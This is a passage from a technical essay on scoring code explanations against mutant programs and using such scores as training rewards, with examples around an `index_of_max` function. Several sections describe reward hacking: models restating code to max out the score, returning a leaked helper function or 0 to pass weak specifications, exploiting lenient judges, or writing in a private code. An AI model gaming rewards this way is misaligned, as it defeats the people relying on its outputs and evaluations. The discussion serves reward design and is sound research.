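Equivalence has no such quick proof, so it makes sense to ask a model for a distinguishing input rather than a verdict. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) likewise had a model generate inputs and compared the programs' outputs on them, because they could not decide equivalence exactly.

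A filter of this kind removes every truly equivalent mutant if the programs are deterministic. It also removes any non-equivalent mutant that the tests fail to distinguish from the original program.

### How a random test misses m1

Mutants that differ from the original only on rare inputs carry the greatest risk of false penalties. Researchers have several names for roughly this kind of mutant. "Stubborn" mutants are not equivalent but are hard to kill. *MEDIC*, a tool that looks for patterns in how data moves through a program, also reports "partially equivalent" mutants, which match the original on some execution paths.

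Suppose an evaluator tests `index_of_max` on lists of five whole numbers, each drawn at random from 1 to 100. Mutant m1 differs from the original exactly when the largest value occurs more than once. The chance that one particular number is *k* and the other four are all smaller is (1/100) × ((k − 1)/100)⁴. Adding this up over all values of *k* and all five positions gives the chance of a single largest value, so the chance of a tie is

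1 − 5 × Σ (1/100) × ((k − 1)/100)⁴ ≈ 0.025, with k running from 1 to 100.

Only about 2.5% of the lists give different results for m1 and the original. The chance that 20 lists all show no difference is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. By contrast, m5, which ignores the last number, differs from the original on 19.5% of the lists, so the chance is only about 1%.

If the evaluator takes m1's survival as a sign of equivalence and removes the mutant, "Returns the position of a largest value" scores 3/3 instead of 3/4. The filter was meant to prevent unfair penalties, but here it hides a real gap in the explanation. This happens most often with rare cases, which short explanations are also most likely to leave out.

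More random tests help, but it takes 120 lists to have a 95% chance of catching m1. Better-chosen inputs require far fewer. If the numbers run from 1 to 10, about 23% of the lists have a tie for the largest value, and 20 lists miss m1 only 0.5% of the time. A single list such as 7, 7 always catches it, and a person or a model could write one after seeing the changed comparison sign.

If some mutants remain undecided, with neither a distinguishing input nor a proof of equivalence, the evaluator can report a range. Suppose 14 mutants have distinguishing inputs and three more are undecided, and an explanation is false of 12 of the 14 and seems to fit all three undecided ones. Its rate is 12/14, or 86%, if the undecided mutants are all equivalent, and 12/17, or 71%, if none are. If an input shows that a true explanation of the output is false of an undecided mutant, that input also distinguishes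 the mutant from the original program, so the mutant is no longer undecided.

### Must an explanation mention ties?

The list 7, 7 proves that m1 behaves differently from the original code. It doesn't settle whether an explanation deserves a penalty for fitting m1, and a better filter for equivalent mutants wouldn't settle that either.

One answer is that every omission should count. Le-Cong and colleagues call a formal specification complete only if it states every property of the function that holds for the program. This standard suits a reader who has to predict the output. For example, if `index_of_max` picks the winner of an auction from a list of bids, the reader needs the rule for ties to know who wins when the highest bids are equal. Penalising every omission also prevents evaluators from excusing gaps in an explanation they favour by calling them unimportant.

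A reader who only wants to know why a program calls `index_of_max` may find "Finds where the largest value is" more useful than a full description. For a longer function, a full description would have to cover every rounding rule, default value and odd input, which could obscure the main point. Summaries in Khatib and colleagues' experiments that were too general to reveal a mutation were therefore not always bad summaries.

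Dai and colleagues distinguish *ambiguous* descriptions, which admit an interpretation the writer did not intend, from *inexact* ones, which omit unimportant details. "Find three distinct elements of a given list that sum to zero" is ambiguous because "distinct" could mean different positions or different values. "Return a positive element of a given list" is inexact because it allows any positive element, and the person asking probably doesn't mind which.

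They define exactness by treating a description as the set of input-output pairs it allows, like the set E earlier. A description is exact if it never allows two different outputs for the same input. "Return a positive element" is inexact because it allows both 1 and 3 for the numbers 1, −1 and 3. "Returns the position of a largest value" is also inexact, because it allows both 0 and 1 for the list 7, 7.

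Inexact descriptions are common even where people try to be precise. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that about 30% of programming-contest problems have no unique correct output. In one of their examples, the programmer must replace each question mark in a string with a letter so that a target string appears in the result with its letters in order. For "??" and the target "a", both "aa" and "ab" are correct. The paper also criticises earlier work for assuming that if two programs behave differently on the same input, at least one must be wrong. An evaluator who penalises an explanation for every non-equivalent mutant it fits makes much the same assumption.

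The analogy with contest problems is limited, because an inexact task lets the programmer make any choice it leaves open, whereas an explanation describes a program in which the programmer has already chosen. Someone who reads "Returns the position of a largest value" doesn't know which position they will get if several values tie. Whether this matters depends on what they want to do with the function, which nobody can work out from the code alone.

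Ambiguous wording is easier to deal with than inexact wording because it is a fault at any level of detail. "Returns the largest value's place in the list" could mean counting from 0 or from 1. If the count starts from 1, the explanation is false, because the original code returns 1, not 2, for the list 3, 7, 2. The writer should fix such wording even for a reader who does not care about ties. For inexact wording, the evaluator should decide in advance how much detail the explanation needs.

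### Speed, errors and internal steps

The same decision determines which programs count as equivalent. If only outputs count, as when Dai and colleagues treat programs as mathematical functions, two sorting functions are equivalent even if one takes a second to sort a million numbers and the other takes hours. Yet the explanation "Sorts the list quickly enough for a million numbers" is true only of the faster one.

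A time limit can also make a slow mutant look different from the original program. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, an input proved a bug if the reference solution ran on it and the other program returned something different, raised an exception or timed out. This is sensible for finding bugs, since a program that never answers is useless. But a mutant that is only slow could exceed a one-second limit and finish within ten. An evaluator who scores only explanations of the output should rerun mutants that time out with a longer limit, and leave any that still don't finish undecided.

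Error types raise a similar problem. Suppose a function raises a `KeyError` when a setting is missing, and the mutant raises a `ValueError`. "Raises an error if the setting is missing" is true of both, but code that catches only `KeyError` will crash with the mutant. A programmer writing that code needs an explanation that includes the error type, while someone who only wants to know whether the function can fail does not.

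Internal steps matter to a student who is learning to trace loops. "Starts comparing at the second number" is true of `index_of_max` and false of m4, although the two always return the same position. For that student, m4 is a useful mutant, because an explanation that fits it omits a detail the student needs. An evaluator who mixes this kind of mutant with the others should say so, because an explanation meant to cover only what the function returns would lose points for omitting the steps.

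### Choosing which differences count

One remedy is to weight each mutant by its semantic size, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the original's. For the random lists of five numbers from 1 to 100, m2 and m3 differ from the original almost always, m5 on 19.5% of lists and m1 on 2.5%. The weighted rate for "Returns the position of a largest value" is then 98.9%. Omitting the rule for ties therefore lowers the rate by about one point instead of 25, which would be far too small a penalty for the auction.

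Another approach is to judge each mutant's relevance before seeing any explanation. A person or a model looks at the mutant and its distinguishing input and decides whether the intended reader would care about the difference. A judge who has already seen a good-looking explanation may excuse whatever it leaves out. The same decisions can be used for every explanation of the function. However, two people may reasonably disagree about m1, and a judge who discards too many mutants makes vague explanations look good. Publishing the discarded mutants with their distinguishing inputs would let others check the decisions.

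The fairest remedy is to decide in advance which question the explanation must answer and to give that question to both the writer and the judge, so that the writer knows what will count as an omission. A prompt such as "Explain this code" doesn't specify this, and an evaluator who later penalises a missing rule for ties is applying a requirement the writer was never given. The table shows how the choice of question changes the scores of two true explanations.

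| Question | Mutants that count | "Returns the position of a largest value" | "Returns the earliest position of the largest value" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the function for? | m2, m3, m5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| What does it return for each non-empty list? | m1, m2, m3, m5 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| How does it find its answer, step by step? | all five | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A fixed question does not remove every borderline case, so the evaluator may still need a relevance judgement for some mutants. But the judge can now compare those mutants with the question.

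In the last row, the second explanation again scores 4/5. That penalty was unfair when the question was about the output, but it is deserved here because the writer was asked for the steps and gave only the result. Adding "comparing from the second number onwards" would reject m4 and raise the score to 5/5.

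## Using the score as a training reward

A score that grades explanations can also be used to train the model that writes them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Scoring errors are therefore more serious in training than in evaluation. A few misjudged explanations make an evaluation slightly wrong, but a model trained on the same scores learns to write more explanations like the ones that scored too high.

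### How models that describe code earn rewards now

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. For models that write descriptions of code, the usual reward is similarity to a reference text, often measured with BLEU, which counts the word sequences two texts share. Masud and colleagues note that this measures shared wording more directly than correct meaning. They still recommend it as the main reward because researchers in this area define success as agreement with the reference.

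Suppose the reference is "Returns the earliest position of the largest value". The false explanation "Returns the last position of the largest value" shares seven of its eight words, while the true explanation "Finds where the maximum first occurs" shares only "the". Rewarding similarity to human descriptions therefore favours plausible wording, even when it is false.

Yao, Peddamail and Sun (2019), in *CoaCor*, showed that rewarding a model for its BLEU score can make its descriptions less useful. They trained a model to describe database queries from the programming site Stack Overflow, then tested whether a search engine that saw only the descriptions could match people's questions to the right queries. The search score is 1 if the right query always comes first. Descriptions from a model trained only to imitate human ones scored 0.424. Further training with the BLEU reward raised the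 BLEU score on most of the test sets but lowered the search score to 0.381.

Yao and colleagues also tried a reward based on whether a description distinguished its query from 49 random others. The search score rose to 0.523, but the descriptions became lists of keywords. One query calculated an average difference between two columns, and its description included "average" and "difference" but also "distinct" and "month", which had no basis in the query. Without a truth check, wrong keywords barely lower the reward as long as the right ones narrow the search. Random alternatives are also much easier to rule out than mutants, which share most of their code with the original.

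No published training run appears to reward English explanations for the mutants they reject. The closest is probably the one in *BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), where a model writes documentation for a piece of code and then rebuilds the code from that documentation. The documentation's reward is the similarity between the original and rebuilt code, from 0 to 1, multiplied by a format score of 0, 0.5 or 1. On Ruby problems, a 3-billion-parameter model went from solving none to 10.6%. It reached only 1.9% when training did not update how it wrote documentation.

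These results concern writing code. Xu and colleagues give only one example of how the documentation changed, in which a vague description of a login function became a list of its steps. Their reward doesn't separately check whether the documentation is true, and similar code can behave differently. If the documentation of `index_of_max` wrongly said "last position", the model would probably rebuild m1, which differs from the original by one character, and earn almost the full reward.

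Two other systems take similar approaches. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) rewarded review comments either for matching the meaning of a human comment or for helping a second model make the right change to the code. *ROSUM-MCTS* (2026) scores summaries of hardware code partly on functional correctness, but uses the score to choose among candidates, not to train the model.

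### Paying specifications for what they rule out

The most direct evidence comes from formal specifications. In *SpecRL*, Huang and colleagues trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs, along with the hints that Dafny's verifier needs to prove them. The reward has four stages, and a specification that fails one stage earns nothing from the later ones.

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
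| The output contains a Dafny program | 0.05 |
| The program compiles | 0.15 |
| The verifier proves that the program meets the specification | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects wrong outputs | 0.50 × share rejected |

The wrong outputs come from negative tests, which Huang and colleagues prepared before training. They had a language model generate five inputs for each method, ran the method on those inputs, and had the model generate three wrong outputs for each input. They then used a second model to find wrong outputs that a weak specification might still allow, and used the results to guide another round of tests.

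The earlier example was a method that returns the largest value in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the correct output is 5, and three tests use the incorrect outputs 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. A fourth test uses the incorrect output 99 for an empty array. A specification that only requires the result for a non-empty array to be at least as large as every element rejects only the 3, so its reward is 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4, or 0.625. Requiring the result to be in the array as well rules out 14 and 100 and raises the reward to 0.875.

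Huang and colleagues started from models that had already learned Dafny from examples, and tested them on 232 contest programs outside the training data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, completeness, the share of wrong outputs rejected, rose from 18.15% to 24.30%. The share of specifications that the verifier accepted nearly doubled, to 10.40%. Completeness can exceed the acceptance rate because it appears to include specifications that failed verification.

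*SpecRL* also trained a model with a reward that compared each specification with a reference. The model received the full reward once the verifier could prove that its specification was at least as strong as the reference. Completeness fell slightly, to 17.58%. One method searched a list for an item with a given name, and its reference specification allowed the method to report wrongly that the item was missing. The model trained with the reference-based reward ruled out this error only for the first item in the list. That already earned the full reward, so covering the other items would not have increased it. The resulting specification rejected five of eight wrong outputs, while the one from the model trained with *SpecRL*'s own reward covered the whole list and rejected all eight.

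To test the parts of the reward, Huang and colleagues removed one at a time from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Specifications verified | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| Full reward | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| No negative tests | below 4.42% | 19.11% |
| No verification stage | below 1.72% | 29.42% |

When trained without the verification stage, the model rejected more wrong outputs than any other variant but produced fewer verified specifications than before training. Rewarding specificity alone carries this risk because a specification that allows no output rejects every negative test. Similarly, the false explanation "Returns the length of the list" rejects every mutant of `index_of_max`.

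However, removing the stage also removed the 0.30 reward, and with it the model's reason to write hints for the verifier, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the truth gate. Some specifications that failed may have been true but unproved. Huang and colleagues did not test a version that kept the 0.30 reward but also gave unverified specifications credit for rejecting wrong outputs.

English explanations have no verifier, and a judge can accept a false one because it sounds right. The negative tests are easier to adapt, because a judge can decide whether an explanation allows the output 2 for the list 3, 7, 7, 2 without anyone building a program that returns 2.

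### Paying tests for catching mutants

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, used mutants in a reward for a coding agent, a model that edits and runs software. The agent fixes a reported bug and writes a test for its own fix. Fixed rules and a separate language model then produce faulty variants of the fix, and the test earns credit for catching them. Only variants that fail the bug's official tests count, which keeps out equivalent mutants. The total reward is

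3.0 × C + 1.0 × V + 0.4 × E + 0.2 × P

where C is 1 for a correct fix and 0 otherwise, V scores the test, E rewards where the agent made its edits, and P rewards reproducing the bug first. V is the share of variants caught, plus 0.5 if the test catches all of them, minus 0.5 if it accepts a wrong fix or 0.25 if it rejects a correct one. The last three terms can differ by at most 2.6 in total, so a correct fix always earns more than a wrong one.

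A variant that crashes counts as caught only if one of the test's assertions fails. The table shows the effect of this rule on 270 bugs that Mohsin and colleagues kept out of training. Precision is the share of correct fixes among those the agent's tests accepted.

| Training | Bugs fixed on first attempt | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for a correct fix only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
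| Full reward | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Full reward, with credit for crashes | 39.6% | 33.0% |

Giving credit for crashes removed more than half of the gain in precision, probably because a test can trigger a crash without checking any output. A reward for explanations should likewise leave out mutants that always crash.

A penalty is weaker than a gate because a useless test can still outscore a good one. Under this formula, a test that fails on every program, including the correct fix, would score 1 + 0.5 − 0.25, or 1.25, for V. A test that accepts the correct fix and catches 70% of the variants would score only 0.70. The agent does not seem to have exploited this, because its tests accepted 80% of correct fixes after training, up from 72%. But another model might. The false explanation about the length of the list would be the English equivalent of a test that fails on every program.

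### A candidate reward for explanations

The simplest reward multiplies the truth check by the rejection rate:

reward = T × R

T is 1 if the explanation passes the truth check and 0 if it fails, and R is the explanation's rejection rate. With the four mutants of `index_of_max`, the reward is 1 for "Returns the earliest position of the largest value", 0.75 for "Returns the position of a largest value" and 0 for "Returns the length of the list".

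An empty explanation also gets no reward, because it rejects no mutants. *SpecRL*'s staged reward would have given 0.50 to a specification that allowed everything, because it passed the verifier, and 0.20 to a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification. Huang and colleagues therefore had to add a rule that gives obviously empty specifications zero.

Multiplying can leave a model with no useful training signal. *SpecRL* uses a common training method that samples eight answers per program and compares each reward with the group's average. If all eight explanations fail the truth check, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. When each explanation has a 10% chance of being true, this happens for 0.9⁸, or 43%, of programs. Xu and colleagues discard batches in which every reward is zero, which avoids pointless updates, but the model then never learns from the hardest programs.

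Rewards for earlier steps can fill this gap in code generation. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes separate rewards for code that a computer can extract from the answer and for code with valid syntax. They would add little here, because almost any explanation is already readable English. Partial credit for each true sentence would give more information, for example:

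- 0.3 × the share of true sentences, if at least one sentence is false;
- 0.3 + 0.7 × R, if every sentence is true and R is above zero;
- 0, if every sentence is true but the explanation rejects no mutants.

Any true explanation that rejects at least one mutant then scores higher than any explanation with a false sentence. But a writer could raise the first part of the reward by surrounding a false claim with trivial truths, so it would be safer to phase out that part once most explanations pass the truth check.

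### Guessing and length

Even with a perfect judge, T × R encourages guessing. Suppose a model has established that `index_of_max` returns the position of a largest value, but not which position it returns when there are ties. An explanation that leaves out ties scores 0.75. Adding "earliest" changes the score to 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right. A model that has established only that the function returns a position in the list scores 0.25 for saying so. A complete guess then raises the expected score even if its chance of being right is just over 25%, so almost three-quarters of such explanations could be false.

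Bottman and Oblomkov studied a similar choice in bug finding. Their reward was 0.3 for answering that a program was correct, whether or not it was, and a different amount, r, for an input that exposed a bug. On a buggy program, trying to expose the bug has the higher expected reward only when the chance of success is above 0.3/r.

Subtracting a penalty c for a false explanation makes guessing less attractive. If the safe explanation earns s and the complete one earns 1, guessing pays when the chance of being right is above

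(s + c) / (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 raises the thresholds in the two examples from 75% to 87.5% and from 25% to 62.5%. A large penalty could push the model towards vague explanations, so its size should depend on how much a false explanation would harm the reader.

Length needs a limit too, because adding a true sentence never lowers R, even if the sentence only copies the code. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a model to summarise an agent's past work, rewards summaries that let another model rebuild missing parts and subtracts a penalty proportional to length. *MIST-RL* (2026) rewards each new software test only for mutants that earlier tests missed, and sentences in an explanation could be rewarded the same way.

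### Judge errors that a model can learn

An evaluator can correct an average score for a judge's known error rates, but training reinforces high-scoring answers regardless of why they scored well. If a judge accepts 5% of false explanations, the chance that it will accept at least one of eight is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. That explanation may then receive the only positive reward in its group, and training will make its wording more common.

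The worst error occurs when the judge accepts a false explanation for the original code and rejects it for the mutants. The explanation then receives the full reward, and correcting the average score cannot show which explanations benefited from this error.

A weak judge may reward explanations that a strong one would penalise. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a language model's explanation of its own behaviour by how well it helps another model, the simulator, predict that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues used this kind of score to test models they had trained to explain language models' answers. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A reward based on a weak simulator would have encouraged those explanations.

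Some of these errors go away if a reader predicts the code's outputs from the explanation and the predictions are checked by running the code. The reader can still make mistakes, so people should also check a sample of high-reward explanations during training. If the reward keeps rising while the share of these explanations that people find true stays flat or falls, the model is probably exploiting the judge.

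### Fixed or fresh mutants

*SpecRL* reused the same negative tests through 20 passes over the training programs. Reusing tests saves the work of generating new ones and makes scores comparable over time, but a model can learn to mention only what those tests usually cover.

Mohsin and colleagues had a language model write new variants during training, in addition to those produced by fixed rules. With the rules alone, the agent repaired 40.4% of the bugs on the first attempt instead of 43.0%, and precision fell from 41.7% to 35.0%. This supports using both rule-based and model-written variants, but it does not show how much writing new ones during training helps, because they did not compare them with a stored set from the same model.

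Even with both kinds, the agent's tests did less well on errors that were less like those in training.

| Source of the wrong fixes | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Rules used in training | 91.0% |
| Rules kept out of training | 84.0% |
| A language model kept out of training | 79.0% |
| Real mistakes by other systems | 74.0% |

A rising rejection rate on the training mutants would therefore overstate how much an explainer had improved. An evaluator should keep mutants from at least one source out of training and report the rejection rate on them separately.

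Fresh mutants should still be the same for all eight explanations of a program, or one may score higher because its mutants were easier. Some mutants can also come from the explanations themselves. Mohsin and colleagues tested each attempt at fixing a bug against wrong fixes from the other attempts. Similarly, a wrong program that fits one explanation could be added to the mutants for all eight.

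### Preference pairs

A training system can also use the score to rank two explanations of the same program. A true explanation ranks above a false one, and if both are true, the one that rejects more mutants from the same set ranks higher. The system then trains the model to make the higher-ranked explanation more likely. Masud and colleagues describe a code-completion system that builds its pairs automatically from reference code, so this kind of training does not require human ratings.

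Pairs make it easy to leave out doubtful cases. If two explanations' scores differ by one mutant and the judge is unreliable, the system can drop the pair. If both explanations are true and one implies the other, the system can rank them without judging any mutants.

However, a pair does not record how large the difference was. Group-based training also loses some of this information, because it divides each reward's distance from the average by the spread within the group. It treats a group with four rewards of 0.75 and four of 1 the same as a group with four of 0 and four of 1, although the lower four explanations are only incomplete in the first group and false in the second. Masud and colleagues cite a method that applies preference rewards only after code has passed its tests. A similar rule for explanations would compare specificity only among true ones and train separately against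 false ones.

Pairs also go out of date once the model stops making the mistakes in them, and someone then has to collect new pairs from its current explanations.

### The cost of scoring

*SpecRL*'s 58,256 negative tests, across 5,002 programs, cost only about $250. Training the four models took about 3,160 GPU hours, and scoring took up 47.8% of each training step.

Using a language model as the judge would require far more work. With eight explanations and 12 mutants per program, each program needs eight truth checks and up to 96 verdicts on mutants. Over *SpecRL*'s 4,389 training programs and 20 passes, that is up to about 9.1 million calls. If the truth check comes first and half the explanations fail it, the judge can skip the mutants for those explanations, which reduces the calls per program from 104 to 56.

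Predicting outputs would take even fewer calls. If two inputs were enough for each program, as they were for `index_of_max`, scoring the eight explanations would take 16 calls per program, or about 1.4 million in total.

A small model could also learn to predict the reward from the text. *RM -RF* (2026) does this for software tests, estimating their results without running any code. For explanations, such a model would make errors that the explainer could learn, so it is better used to discard weak candidates before the full check than to set the final reward.

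## Restating the code instead of explaining it

A model trained on the reward T × R could earn the maximum for `index_of_max` with this text:

> The function sets `best` to 0, then runs `i` from 1 to the last position. Whenever `xs[i]` is greater than `xs[best]`, it sets `best` to `i`. It then returns `best`.

This is a restatement, which repeats the code line by line without saying what the code achieves. It passes the truth check, and it is false of all four non-equivalent mutants because each changes something it describes. m1 and m2 change the comparison, m3 changes the returned value, and m5 changes where the loop ends. It therefore scores 1, the same as "Returns the index of the first largest element".

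Changing the weights for truth and rejection cannot break the tie. Anyone who follows the restatement's four sentences arrives at the program's output for every list. On lists of three numbers from 0 to 2, the restatement and the explanation therefore allow the same 27 input-output pairs. They differ in how much work it takes to get from the words to the behaviour, which the score does not measure. If the evaluator forgets to remove the equivalent mutant m4, whose loop starts at 0, the restatement scores higher, with five rejections to the explanation's four.

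A restatement is also safer to write. To explain the function, a model has to work out what the loop achieves and what happens in a tie, and it may get either wrong. It can restate the lines without knowing either. Suppose 90% of a model's explanations are true and all of those reject every mutant. The explanations then score 0.9 on average, while accurate restatements score 1. Subtracting a penalty of 1 for each false text, which discourages guessing, lowers the explanations' average to 0.8 and makes restating even more attractive.

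### Copying what is already in the input

Allamanis and colleagues foresaw this problem in their round-trip test. A model asked to describe code could recite it instead, then rebuild the program by copying and earn a perfect score. They considered this unlikely with ordinary training, but thought it could arise naturally if someone trained a model on the score itself.

A related shortcut appeared in training on formal verification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs that met given specifications. Its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then read its answers to five of those tasks. One specification, for the area left on a farm, required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper function that came with the task and already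 contained the formula. The model returned `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)` and earned the full reward. Tan calls this specification leakage. Another specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0.

Only five tasks were examined, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from such shortcuts. In response, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the specifications in a larger collection and kept 1,149 of its 2,334 tasks. Filtering tasks cannot remove the leak when evaluating explanations, because whoever writes an explanation has to see the code. *SpecRL*'s rule that obviously empty specifications earn nothing would not help either, because a restatement of the code is not empty.

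Šekrst and Geld make a more general argument about training on reconstruction. Their paper concerns explanations of a language model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state, rather than explanations of code. They divide a description into a part that identifies the state and a part that characterises what the state does. In one of their examples, the first part is that the state responds to words such as "sorry", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activations, deleting the second doesn't lower the reconstruction score. Replacing the second part with a false account changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt activations.

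At the extreme, the describing model could quote its context exactly, or write in a private code that the rebuilding model can read and people cannot. The method's developers acknowledged both possibilities but had not seen either. They penalised the describing model for drifting from its initial writing style, and when they paraphrased its descriptions they found little sign of a hidden code.

Like the exact quotation, a restatement contains everything needed to rebuild the program but leaves the reader to work out what the program is for. The truth check removes false descriptions of the program's behaviour but does not require the writer to explain more than the steps. Paraphrasing would not expose a restatement either, because a model can rebuild the program just as well from the same steps in other words.

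### Purpose and line-by-line answers

Programming teachers have long distinguished between these two kinds of answer. In an "explain in plain English" question, students see a short piece of code and describe what it does. Researchers often classify the answers with the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), a general scale for the quality of students' work. An answer is *relational* if it summarises the code's purpose and *multistructural* if it describes the code line by line. The lower levels are for answers that cover only part of the code and answers that show little understanding of programming.

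Lister, Simon and colleagues, in *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2006), asked 108 students in a first programming exam to explain a piece of code. The code set a variable to true, compared each number in an array with the next, and set the variable to false if the first number was larger. A third of the students and seven of eight educators said that the code checks whether the array is sorted. Half of the students described how the code worked without mentioning sorting.

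A student might have understood the code's purpose but thought the question asked for the steps. Lister and colleagues counted answers that gave both the steps and the purpose as relational. They doubted that the wording explained the result, because nearly all the educators had not read the question that way. *Going SOLO to assess novice programmers* tested this explanation with a less ambiguous instruction, and many students still answered line by line.

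However, a reader who looks for the code's purpose can miss details that change its result. Lister and colleagues also asked the eight educators to work out the result of a loop that appears to count the numbers two sorted arrays have in common. The loop stops before it reaches the first position in either array, so it finds two matches and misses a third. Two of the five educators who inferred the purpose overlooked the early stop and gave the wrong result. The explanation "counts the numbers that the arrays have in common" is false of this code, although a careful restatement of the loop's condition would be true. Mutant m5 can mislead readers in the same way, because it looks like a search for the largest value but ignores the last number.

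Teachers' marks can differ sharply from the rejection rate. In *A Validated Scoring Rubric for Explain-in-Plain-English Questions*, Chen, Azad and colleagues (2020) scored 10,024 answers from 0 to 6. One question used code that finds the index of the smallest number. A long line-by-line answer received a 1 because it showed no ability to describe the code at a higher level than its individual statements, although its last sentence was also muddled. An answer that gave only "the index of the minimum integer" received a 6, although it didn't mention ties. The equivalent answer for `index_of_max` rejects three of four mutants, while an accurate restatement rejects all four.

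These marks are an imperfect standard. For a program that printed each number on its own line, one of Chen and colleagues' graders gave a 6 to answers that didn't mention the separate lines, while the other gave the same answers a 3. Studies also differ on whether an answer may include the code's steps. Chen and colleagues allow them if the answer also states the purpose correctly, but Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, accepted only answers without low-level detail.

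Smith and Zilles' automatic grader, which passes any answer that GPT-4 can turn into working code, agreed least with human graders on very simple functions. For a function that returned `sum(lst)/len(lst)`, the human graders marked down answers such as "the sum of the list divided by its length" because they wanted the word "average", but GPT-4 wrote working code from those answers. Agreement was better on longer code, which students rarely described line by line. It may not be better for a trained model's explanations of longer code, because a model can restate long code line by line as easily as short code.

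*Counting the Trees in the Forest* describes a grader built to separate purpose-level answers from line-by-line ones. GPT-4o splits each answer into segments and matches each segment to the lines of code it describes. A purpose-level answer should produce one segment covering the whole function, and a line-by-line answer should produce several. The researchers tested the grader on eight questions, with 200 human-classified answers to each. When they counted every answer with more than one segment as line-by-line, the grader agreed with people 68% of the time. Agreement rose to 81% (Cohen's kappa 0.61) when they ignored segments that described only the function's name and inputs.

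Segment counts overlapped considerably between the two kinds of answer, which limits how well any cutoff can work. A cutoff could also count against complete answers. For example, "Returns the index of the first zero, or −1 if there is none" describes the purpose, but the grader would probably split it into two segments. Using this count in a reward would discourage a writer from mentioning exceptions, which the mutants often test.

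### Limits on length and wording

The simplest countermeasure is to limit the length of the explanation, as Smith and Zilles suggest. Allamanis and colleagues chose their 128-character cap so that wordy models would gain no advantage. But a writer can fit `index_of_max` into 84 characters:

> From best = 0, for each i from 1 on, set best to i if xs[i] > xs[best]; return best.

"Returns the earliest position of the largest value" is 50 characters long, so a limit of 60 would allow this explanation and exclude the restatement. But the evaluator would already need to know a good explanation to choose that limit, and a function with several exceptions would need a higher one. No limit helps with the averaging function, because its restatement is barely longer than a statement of its purpose.

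A very strict length limit can prevent line-by-line answers, but it can also make answers too vague. In *ReDefining Code Comprehension*, Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025) asked 366 students in a final exam to describe a function by giving it a name of at most ten words. The average name had no more than four words on every question, and line-by-line answers almost disappeared. GPT-4o guessed the right code from some names that were too vague, with the help of the function's inputs. For example, it wrote correct code from the name `count_strings` for a function that counts the strings of a given length. Generating five programs and requiring all of them to pass rejected that name but still accepted `count_same_length`. Mutants would help here, since `count_strings` also fits a program that counts strings shorter than the given length.

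Another option is to penalise words that the explanation shares with the code, or to ban variable names and programming terms altogether. A writer can get around both by paraphrasing:

> Put a marker on the first number. Go through the rest in order, and move the marker only when you meet a number bigger than the marked one. The answer is the marker's position.

This text uses none of the variable names but still lists the program's steps. The penalty could also apply to a good explanation. If a programmer writes the function as `xs.index(max(xs))`, the explanation "the index of the maximum" shares its two main words with the code because the code is already clear.

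A more ambitious test is whether a reader could infer the text from the code. *Deep Learning to Detect Redundant Method Comments* (2018) introduced a tool that flags comments that can be inferred this way. According to the paper, such comments need not all be poor, but those a tool can easily detect are likely to be uninformative. The test is harder to apply to explanations, because every true statement about a function's output follows from its code. For example, "Returns the earliest position of the largest value" can be inferred from the code, but it is useful because it saves the reader from having to work that out.

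### A reader of limited ability

An evaluator could instead have a weak reader predict outputs from the text, but this exposes a restatement only if the reader cannot work out the outputs from one. Smith and Zilles told GPT-4 to pretend to be a beginner with a rudimentary understanding of programming, and it still turned line-by-line answers into working programs. Human beginners can also follow steps. When 615 students were given the loop that stops early, 65% gave the right result. Recordings of some of them thinking aloud showed that they almost always traced the code without stating what it was for.

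Limiting the number of steps the reader can take would be better. The evaluator could demand an immediate answer to a question about many lists at once, such as "Can adding a smaller number to the end of the list change the result?" A reader given the explanation can see that the answer is no, while one given the restatement has to reason about the loop first. But a strong model may do that reasoning instantly, and a very weak one may fail even with a good explanation. Another danger is that explanations that help weak readers may mislead strong ones, as happened in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments.

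### Testing the text on an equivalent program

Mutation testing changes the behaviour and keeps most of the code. The evaluator can also do the reverse, and check whether the text is still true of a program that does the same job in a different way. This version of `index_of_max` scans from the right:

```python
def index_of_max(xs):
    best = len(xs) - 1
    for i in range(len(xs) - 2, -1, -1):
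        if xs[i] >= xs[best]:
            best = i
    return best
```

For the list 3, 7, 7, 2, `best` starts at position 3. It moves to position 2 because 7 is at least 2, then to position 1 because the two 7s are equal, and it stays there because 3 is smaller than 7. The function returns 1, as the original does, and both functions return the same result for every non-empty list.

The explanation is true of this program, but the restatement is false because the program does not set `best` to 0, does not start `i` at 1, and also updates `best` when the values are equal.

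| Text | Mutants rejected | True of m4 | True of the scan from the right | True of `xs.index(max(xs))` |
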